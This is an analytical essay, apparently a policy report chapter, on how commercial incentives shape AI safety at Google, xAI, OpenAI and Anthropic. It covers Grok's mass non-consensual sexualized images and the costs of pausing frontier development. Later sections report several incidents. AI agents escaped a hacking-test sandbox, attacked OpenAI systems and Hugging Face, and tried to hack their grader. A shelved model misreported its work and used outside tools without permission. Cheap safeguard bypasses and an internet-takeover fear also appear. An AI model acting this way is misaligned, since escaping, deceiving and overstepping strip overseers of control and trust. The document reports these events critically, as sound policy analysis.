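Argon also usually declines to answer when it cannot answer correctly, which suits a search company. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a test of factual knowledge in which models may skip questions. Argon answered 50 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 63 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, Argon gave a wrong answer to 15 percent and Astra to 51 percent. Out of 100 questions, Argon would get about 8 wrong and Astra about 19.

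A company that needs people to trust its answers might well give up some correct answers for fewer false ones. There is no direct evidence that Google trained Argon this way for the sake of Search. Google's earlier models invented answers more often, and it put those models in Search too.

### How Search drew attention away from coding

Google's concern with protecting Search may be part of the reason Gemini fell behind in early 2026. One of the DeepMind engineers who blamed Gemini's delays on the neglect of coding told Nolan that this neglect came about because Google was preoccupied in the summer of 2025 with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, Google's rivals were working on models that write software and carry out long tasks. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in these areas and said its teams were focused on doing so.

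A search company has reason to see chatbots as its main threat, because people use both search engines and chatbots to answer questions. Coding agents take few searches away from Google, but coding tools later became the basis for products that do office work.

The evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes from one anonymous engineer looking back after the strategy had failed. Google also had other problems at the time. Staff described burnout to Nolan, several well-known researchers left for competitors, and Mills mentions poor morale as another cause of the delay. Meta also trailed in early 2026, though it has no search engine to protect.

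Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it recovered quickly with Argon. Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's general index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous model of that class. On Terminal Bench 4, a test of command-line work, Google's score rose from about 4 percent to 57 percent. Bloomberg reported that some employees found Argon disappointing in internal use, which Google denied. Neglecting coding set Google back by months, but it remained among the leaders.

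Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google's applications, cloud business and chips meant it could do very well without being at the frontier.

This suggests that Google has a weaker incentive to race than a specialized lab. If Claude fell a year behind, Anthropic would lose customers while still owing its cloud providers billions of dollars, whereas Google in the same position would still have Search. But Google's managers have not behaved as though they could wait. Pichai asked staff to accelerate in August 2026, when Search was still highly profitable. A large income lets a company slow down, but it also pays for an attempt to catch up.

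### Safety grades by type of company

If product businesses make companies more careful, integrated firms should do well in comparisons of safety practices. The most recent broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The *AI Safety Index* compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers, using evidence collected up to June 3.

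Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using the American scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). The institute averaged the experts' grades in each of the six areas, then averaged the six results.

| Company | Type | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Specialized lab | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | Specialized lab | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
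| Google DeepMind | Integrated firm | C | 2.01 | C+ | C− |
| Meta | Integrated firm | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Specialized lab | D− | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Integrated firm | D− | 0.87 | F | D− |
| xAI | Integrated firm | F | 0.65 | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | Specialized lab | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Specialized lab | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The five specialized labs average 1.32 and the four integrated firms 1.21, which is nearly the same. Specialized labs have the two highest scores and the two lowest. Among the American companies, the specialized labs average 2.47 and the integrated firms 1.33, but that compares only two labs with three firms. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so its score may reflect who started the company more than what it owns.

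Google matched the two leading labs on risk assessment and fell furthest behind them on governance. The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google can halt a release independently of its executives, a weakness that the history of DeepMind's failed boards would also suggest. They criticized Google for having no formal audit, but praised its watermarks for AI-generated content and its decision to extend its safety framework to models used inside the company.

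The governance grade partly reflects ownership, because one of its indicators is whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic gets credit for its trust, which a division of a listed company can hardly match. Anthropic would still lead without the governance grades, so this indicator does not explain the whole gap.

A large audience can also lower a company's grade, because the reviewers considered real incidents and a product with more users tends to have more of them. The reviewers also faulted Google DeepMind over lawsuits about suicides and self-harm linked to Character.AI's chatbot. Google had rehired Shazeer and De Freitas in 2024 and licensed their company's technology. Google's caution over LaMDA had kept an early chatbot out of its own products, but it did not prevent the two from building one at Character.AI after they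 left.

The institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information and cannot check what companies say about themselves. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey, which makes their practices harder to assess. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute also campaigns on AI, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute organized.

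The grades also predate some important events. According to Mills, by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their agents had misbehaved. Their high grades did not mean their models were under control. A July test of four models was more favorable to the two labs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that attackers could break the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

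The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants its index to put reputational pressure on companies. This should work best on a company with a valuable brand, like Google. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all weakened earlier promises to pause development, so concern for reputation has not made Google or the others keep their promises.

### Slower, faster or in another direction

Google's record fits the worked example fairly well. Its search business slowed its release of chatbots until a rival had a popular one, then sped it up. Google became more willing to take risks within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so Search is unlikely to restrain the company during a close race.

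The effect on frontier research is harder to establish. Search pays for much of that research and gives Google a reason to favor accurate, inexpensive answers over agents that work alone for hours. If the engineer's account is right, this redirected Google's work in 2025 and delayed some of its most advanced abilities. The delay had some value for safety, since agents that can write and run software can also do more damage. But Google didn't choose the delay for that reason, and it reversed course once it saw the consequences of neglecting agents.

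Google's fear of a public failure gives it a reason to test carefully before a release, but at present its fear of losing users to a competitor tends to outweigh that. A rule requiring every developer, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to complete the same tests could change this. Google would lose fewer users by taking the time to find its own mistakes, and its concern for its reputation would give it another reason to follow the rule.

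## Grok on X: releasing a model to an existing audience

Google kept its chatbot from the public for more than a year, partly because mistakes could damage Search. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, also had a large audience, on the social network X. It connected its chatbot, Grok, to X in a way that let any user make Grok post a picture publicly. In December 2025 and January 2026, Grok's account posted millions of sexualized images, many of them photos of women altered without their consent.

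### How X and xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, renamed it X, and founded xAI in March 2023. xAI released Grok that November, at first only to some of X's paying subscribers, and opened it to all X users about a year later. In March 2025 xAI bought X with its own shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt.

SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, a few weeks after the worst of the image episode. In *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, Gerut (2026) describes the deal as an unconventional combination of two private companies ahead of a stock market listing. SpaceX has since renamed the AI business twice, most recently to SpaceX Super Intelligence.

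Musk already controlled all three companies, so the mergers barely changed who made the decisions. But while X and xAI were separate, they had different shareholders, and X could in principle have set conditions for Grok's place on its site. Now one management runs the model, the network and the data centers, some of which it rents to rivals. Musk has about 82 percent of the votes at SpaceX, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him.

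### A chatbot that anyone can call into a conversation

To use Grok on X, a person replies to a post, mentions @Grok and types a request. Grok's account then publicly posts the result in the same conversation. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95 percent were replies, nearly all from people who had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image.

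An X user could have Grok digitally undress a stranger in a photo by writing one short reply to her post, and the result appeared under that post. With an ordinary image app, the user would have had to save the photo, upload it, generate the image and then publish it somewhere. If another company had owned Grok, X could have suspended Grok's account to protect its users, but xAI owned both, so Musk controlled that decision too.

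### From December 20 to January 15

Cases of Grok undressing women in photos had surfaced by May 2025. Harrison Dupré, in *Live Coverage*, a running timeline on the news site Futurism, dates the start of a later surge to December 20 to 22, when a growing number of users got Grok to produce pictures of scantily dressed women and then make the clothes transparent. On December 24, Musk announced a feature that let users edit images and videos on X with Grok without the original poster's permission.

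Requests for Grok to put women in bikinis spread between December 28 and 31. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest in the feature surged, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Requests peaked at 199,612 on January 2, according to a Peryton Intelligence count cited in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). French ministers reported X to prosecutors that day, and India gave X 72 hours to describe what it was doing about the images. Musk posted laughing emojis about a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini.

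*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by January 3, Grok's account had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards" and that a fix was urgent. The chatbot writes that account's posts, so this was not clearly a statement by xAI. The feature stayed available, and Musk put the responsibility on users, warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

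Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X and xAI on January 5, and a European Commission spokesperson called the images illegal and disgusting. A day later, users could still get results with requests such as "put her in a transparent bikini," according to Fortune (2026). That same day, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the site had just seen its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images.

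X imposed its first restriction on January 8 and 9, when it began letting only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account. Requests had been free up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The number of images fell sharply, but anyone could still make them for free in Grok's separate app or with an "Edit image" button on X.

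On January 14, X said that its Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also promised to block such images in places where they are illegal. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept open an investigation it had begun two days earlier. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. On January 15, reporters for several outlets, including some in Britain, could still use Grok's app and website to make nude images of real people.

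### How many images

Outsiders could count the images because Grok posted them in public. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. Conger and colleagues got the total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces a separate estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that Musk once sued over its research on X. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh measured a single day for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

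| Source | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images from January 1 to 7; reporters checked a selection | At least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | December 29 to January 8 | AI-assisted analysis of a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million | 65 percent, or 3.0 million, were sexualized images of women, men or children |
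| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | An AI model described 20,000 images; a manual check of 100 agreed | 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours on January 5 and 6 | Analysis of images Grok's account posted | About 6,700 sexualized images an hour |

The estimates differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. The New York Times total covers only women and is a deliberately conservative count, while the CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH also did not examine the original photos or establish who had consented. Its 3 million therefore includes some pictures that people requested of themselves. Bouchaud's report gives only a share, but the other three results work out to thousands of sexualized images an hour.

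The figure for children is less precise. The CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. With so few cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the group classified every image correctly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still accessible on January 15, the day after X's announcement.

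Nobody could make a similar count for the separate app and website, where people generate images in private. AI Forensics recovered about 800 pieces of content from them and found much more graphic material, including sexual images of people who looked very young. Public posting worsened the harm on X, but it also gave researchers and regulators the evidence they needed.

### Governments respond

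Three Asian governments acted fastest. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia on January 11 and the Philippines on January 16. The Philippines restored access after five days and Malaysia after twelve, both following promises of new safeguards. Indonesia restored access on February 1. Japan summoned X's local subsidiary, but Japan's AI law has no penalties.

Britain's case has moved slowly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. The duties Ofcom was enforcing apply to services where users encounter one another's content, so it could examine Grok's pictures on X but not those made in Grok's own app.

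Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, lists the case as open, with no finding against X. By then Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to illegal content, after X fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Britain's data protection regulator opened investigations into xAI as well as X in February.

The EU first applied its Digital Services Act, which requires a very large platform to assess the risks of important new functions before launching them. On January 26, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The Commission has not announced a decision. It had already fined X €120 million for other violations of the same law in early December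 2025, a few weeks before the surge began, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems*.

French investigators searched X's Paris offices in February as part of a wider case, and Musk ignored a summons to a hearing in April. Irish police had 244 investigations involving Grok by March, about half of them related to child sexual abuse material. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had violated the country's privacy law.

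In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14, and 35 state attorneys general told xAI on January 23 to stop Grok from producing sexual deepfakes. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over altered pictures of her, and xAI countersued, saying she had broken its terms of service. Three Tennessee teenagers and the city of Baltimore filed suits in March.

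### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Legislators added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, during negotiations. The Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025, before the surge on X.

The Digital Services Act case concerns X as a platform, whereas the AI Act applies to AI systems wherever people use them. The new ban can therefore cover Grok's separate app, which was beyond Ofcom's powers in the British case. An app sold for undressing people is easy to identify, but Grok is a general image tool that also does this, so enforcement will probably depend on how well its safeguards work.

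SpaceX's purchase of xAI also raised the possible penalty. Breaking one of the AI Act's prohibitions can cost a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For xAI alone, with $3.2 billion in revenue in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $220 million. SpaceX had $18.7 billion in revenue, so the maximum would be about $1.3 billion if the Commission treats the group as one undertaking.

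### One harmful output in a million

A model that seems safe in testing can still do a lot of harm once it has a large audience. If it produces one harmful output per million uses, a billion uses a day would produce 1,000 harmful outputs daily. Testers who try the model 100,000 times have about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. They would need about 3 million tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

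In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group and widens access as it learns what goes wrong. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November. Google's gradual release of Gemini 4 is a recent example. The table assumes that the developer takes two days to notice and fix a problem.

| Who has access | Uses per day | Harmful outputs per day | Time for a 95 percent chance of at least one | Harmful outputs in two days |
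|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test group | 100,000 | 0.1 | 30 days | 0.2 |
| One percent of users | 10 million | 10 | 7 hours | 20 |
| Everyone | 1 billion | 1,000 | 4 minutes | 2,000 |

Releasing the model to one percent of users exposes the same problem within hours, with a hundredth of the harm. A small test group is even safer but may find nothing for weeks. A staged release works less well against deliberate misuse, because the people most likely to abuse a feature may not be in the early groups.

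A billion uses a day is realistic for the largest companies. Google said in July 2025 that AI Overviews in Search had more than 2 billion monthly users, who would produce a billion uses a day if each saw an answer every other day. Meta said in May 2025 that its assistant, which is built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, had reached 1 billion monthly users. Both audiences are probably larger now. X is smaller, but Musk said it had more than 600 million active users when xAI bought it. A specialized lab has to build its audience gradually, which often gives it something like a staged release even if it didn't plan one.

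Grok failed often enough that a trial with a hundred ordinary X users would very likely have revealed the problem. About half of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed people in minimal clothing. Staged release helps a company that wants to find such a problem and is willing to stop when it does. But xAI had seen cases since May and still made editing easier in December.

### What the episode cost the owner

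Musk's companies had less to fear than Google from offending the public, even though X, xAI and SpaceX all depend on Musk's reputation and a scandal at one might make him more careful with the others. Google stopped its image generator from making pictures of people for months in 2024 after a much less harmful failure than Grok's. Fortune notes that Musk sells Grok as an edgier alternative to chatbots with more safeguards, and xAI's image generator had a "spicy mode" for adult content.

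Advertisers do not seem to have responded to the Grok images with cuts comparable to those that followed Musk's purchase of X in 2022. Many large brands reduced their spending then, which left little to withdraw, and X sued several of them in 2024 over what it called an illegal boycott.

Apple and Google had more power, because they can remove an app from most of the world's phones. Three US senators and a coalition of campaigners asked them in January to remove X and Grok, but both apps stayed available. Google competes with Grok, but its parent, Alphabet, owns about 7 percent of SpaceX's main class of shares, so Google could be accused of self-interest whether it removed the apps or kept them.

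Investors kept funding xAI, which raised $20 billion in January, the month of the scandal, according to *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* (Asplund, 2026). When The Atlantic asked a number of X's large investors whether they endorsed this use of Grok, none answered. SpaceX's purchase in February valued xAI at $250 billion, about three times its value in March 2025, but Musk was on both sides of that deal. SpaceX's June listing is better evidence of investors' views, because outside investors bought shares at a price that valued the company at $1.77 trillion. Most of them were probably investing in the rockets, satellites and data centers, and the image scandal was a small part of the risk in so large a company.

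xAI also kept its image generator. By March 19 it had limited image generation in Grok's app and website to paying subscribers. This probably reduced the number of images, but it also gave people a reason to subscribe, since the feature had been free.

### A fix within hours

An integrated firm can also fix a mistake without negotiating with other companies. xAI controlled the model, the account that posted its output and the site where people saw it, so it could have switched off image editing everywhere with a single decision.

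Two other incidents suggest the company could act quickly when it wanted to. After Grok posted praise of Hitler in July 2025, xAI within about a day stopped the account from posting text replies. When Ofcom told X in 2026 about the fault in its age checks, X made what the regulator called "immediate changes."

In January, X took six days after the first official complaints to restrict Grok's image feature at all, and twelve to bar edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The New York Times estimated that Grok was posting an average of about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day. At that rate, turning the feature off on January 2 instead of limiting it on January 8 would have prevented roughly 1.2 million of them.

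X said throughout that it removed illegal content and suspended offenders, and Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. X could have suspended edits of other people's photos without shutting down the rest of Grok, a popular tool that a company may reasonably want to keep running while it blocks the abuse. X already had the engineers, servers and authority to suspend those edits.

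The later fixes were also incomplete. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit AI-generated content was still on Grok's platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualized images of people, even when the user said the people pictured had not consented.

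## Stopping work on a frontier model: what it costs and what it achieves

xAI could have switched off Grok's image editing in January 2026 and left the rest of Grok running, so stopping would have cost it little. A company that stops work on a frontier model has more to lose. It has to keep paying for chips and data centers, and its rivals can use the time to overtake it. In a unilateral pause, one developer halts frontier training while the others continue, and they may even end up training on the hardware it was using.

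### Money already spent and money still owed

A sunk cost is money that a company has spent and can't get back. Suppose a lab has spent $2 billion training a model. Releasing the model would bring in $3 billion but cost the lab $4 billion in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. The lab would lose another $1 billion by releasing the model, so it should shelve the model instead. The $2 billion is gone either way and shouldn't affect the choice, though managers who have to explain the spending to investors may find that hard to accept.

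A lab with a firm lease at $500 million a month will owe $3 billion over the next six months whether or not it releases anything, so the lease doesn't make a release more worthwhile. But the lab needs cash to make its fixed payments, which limits how long it can wait. With $12 billion in the bank, fixed costs of $1.5 billion a month and revenue of $500 million a month, it could last a year, or eight months without the revenue.

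Debt can distort a company's decision about whether to stop work on a model. When the company is close to default, its shareholders have little left to lose, and its lenders bear most of any further loss. Shareholders may then favor a risky release that might rescue the company, even if it will probably do more harm than good.

An integrated firm such as Google has already bought most of the chips it trains on, so that cost is sunk. During a pause it would still pay for staff, buildings and new chips on order, and it would forgo the income it could have earned by renting the idle chips to cloud customers. But that lost income would not be a cash expense, and revenue from Search would cover the other costs.

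### What a six-month delay would cost OpenAI

OpenAI has no such second business and already spends about twice its revenue. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. This implies costs of about $20.9 billion for the quarter, or $41.8 billion over six months at that rate.

The table shows how much a six-month delay to a new model might add to the shortfall. It assumes that costs stay the same, that the new model would have raised revenue by 20 percent, and that in the worst case the delay reduces existing revenue by a fifth.

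| Over six months | Revenue | Costs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model launches on time | $24.0 billion | $41.8 billion | $17.8 billion |
| Model is late, customers stay | $20.0 billion | $41.8 billion | $21.8 billion |
| Model is late, some customers leave | $16.0 billion | $41.8 billion | $25.8 billion |

On these assumptions, the delay would cost OpenAI between $4 billion and $8 billion, much less than the $17.8 billion it would have to raise from investors or lenders even if the model came out on time. The greater danger is that a delay might make investors less willing to provide the $17.8 billion. The $50 billion investment that Amazon announced in February equals about 14 months of losses at the rate in the middle row.

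The long-term contracts make later delays more expensive. OpenAI's $300 billion agreement with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, or $30 billion over six months. Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter and at that rate would earn $20 billion over six months. If OpenAI's revenue for those six months stayed at $20 billion, it would be $30 billion short of the $50 billion it owed these two suppliers, before paying its staff or anyone else.

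This second estimate fits a later year better than it fits 2026. Payments under such contracts usually start low and rise as data centers open. Part of Microsoft's income is a share of OpenAI's revenue, so that part would fall if OpenAI's sales fell. OpenAI's revenue will probably also be higher by the time Oracle's bills reach their average. But if revenue grows more slowly than the bills, OpenAI will find it harder to postpone a model in 2028 than it does now.

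Anthropic has more financial room to pause. Its contractual payments for the coming year are only slightly higher than its annualized third-quarter revenue, and it has $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could delay a model by six months, lose a fifth of its revenue and still pay its suppliers, so its reasons for not stopping have more to do with competition than with solvency.

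### Two weeks in August

OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer of 2026. In July, several of its models broke out of the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards. They got into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that nobody had told them to attack.

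OpenAI responded by halting research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let the work restart one piece at a time. On August 7 it decided that Astra, an unreleased model that had not taken part in the break-in, might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, had committed it to pausing development at that point.

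The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models and tested its safeguards. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems, and safety research had priority.

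OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Its expanded monitoring will continue after the pause, and OpenAI estimates that this uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of the work it monitors. At that rate, a group of chips that could run 120 tasks without the monitoring can run 100 with it. Staff are supposed to stop an activity if the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes.

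Fortune called this OpenAI's first pause in any part of development for safety reasons. The pause was short, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after deciding the model might be critically dangerous. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations got the model first, with paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

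Even so, the pause made another escape from OpenAI's laboratory less likely, whatever Google or Anthropic did, because OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. Slowing the whole industry is a different aim, and OpenAI did not expect its rivals to stop advancing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the need to prepare for similar developments elsewhere.

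### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) describes the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

OpenAI shelved a new AI model that "didn't quite meet the bar," according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said the model had become worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

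When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up one upgrade and continued its other work. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* had come out the week before. Its researchers turned to improving the safety of future models that they expected to be more capable, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

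OpenAI had already spent the money to train GPT-6.1, so the decision cost it only the extra income the model would have earned before its replacement arrived. If GPT-6.1 would have raised revenue by 5 percent for six weeks, that loss would be about $230 million at the third-quarter rate, or roughly 1 percent of what OpenAI spends in a quarter. A lab with a single large launch each year would lose far more by skipping it than a company that releases models this often.

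Two days later, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to its first partners. Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index, so OpenAI was holding back an improvement just as a rival caught up. Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, later reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI said it was growing rapidly. Holding back the model may have contributed to any slowdown, but so may competition from Gemini 4.

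The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a release. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do when safety and sales conflict more sharply, because business customers don't want an agent that misreports its work and uses their software without permission. A model that served customers reliably but could help someone build a weapon would be a harder test.

By November OpenAI was requiring more evidence before each release, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that this was slowing the company down. A developer can accept a series of short delays like these without deciding to pause.

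### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, to stop training more powerful models if their abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

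This argument is reasonable if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and they would not follow its example. But any lab that believes it is more careful can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. OpenAI's experience suggests that promises to pause can have some effect. Its framework called for a pause when a model reached the critical level, and six months after Anthropic dropped its rule, OpenAI halted at least part of its training.

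In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few weeks later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Amodei made that admission in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published in mid-September. It argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Amodei was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable group with the same faults might be able to take over the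 entire internet within six to twelve months.

In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because models were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous one might behave. Current models deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study this behavior. If labs used an extra year or two for that research, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The essay proposes three steps:

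- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

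Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and only the commitment on evaluators took effect immediately. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. It also says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the one in the old rule, which depended on whether Anthropic could control its own next model.

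### Who wants to slow down

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the September essay. Karpf was more critical and objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead can gain from a general slowdown, because it makes the existing order harder to change. That incentive doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, but it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limits.

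Meta, which was behind, took the opposite position. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a review before release and argued that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He suggested that companies instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff while training continues. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares Meta's position with those of four other companies.

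Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would strengthen the government's existing testing center but does not address whether it should be able to stop a model. Google proposes an industry-funded body supervised by the government. Developers would certify their own models to this body before releasing significantly more capable ones. Pielemeier and colleagues point out that because Google frames this as certification, the government would have no general power to block a release.

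These positions fit each company's place in the race about as well as they fit its structure. Google and Meta, both integrated firms, oppose a government veto, while a specialized lab asks for one. But Musk, whose firm is also integrated but trails the leaders, welcomed Amodei's proposal. SpaceX earns a great deal from renting hardware to Anthropic, which may make a slowdown easier for him to accept, though an actual slowdown could reduce its customers' need for chips.

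The Trump administration backed parts of the plan. The White House accord of September 2026 advocated steps on evaluators similar to Anthropic's, and the administration set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed both, but neither would slow training by itself.

By the end of November, OpenAI also favored some limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI hopes to achieve this through agreements among labs and government measures that change the labs' incentives. Every major lab now has a reason to say it supports a slowdown if the others join, but very little reason to slow down first.

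### Where the freed computing power goes

If one lab stops first, its rivals may also take over the hardware it was using. Economists describe a similar problem in climate policy as "leakage". When one country restricts emissions, some of its factories move to another country and pollute there.

Suppose the pausing lab gives up C units of compute and its rivals already hold R. If its owners rent a share s of the freed compute to those rivals, the rivals' compute rises to R + sC, a proportional increase of sC ÷ R. The table uses C = 20 and R = 80.

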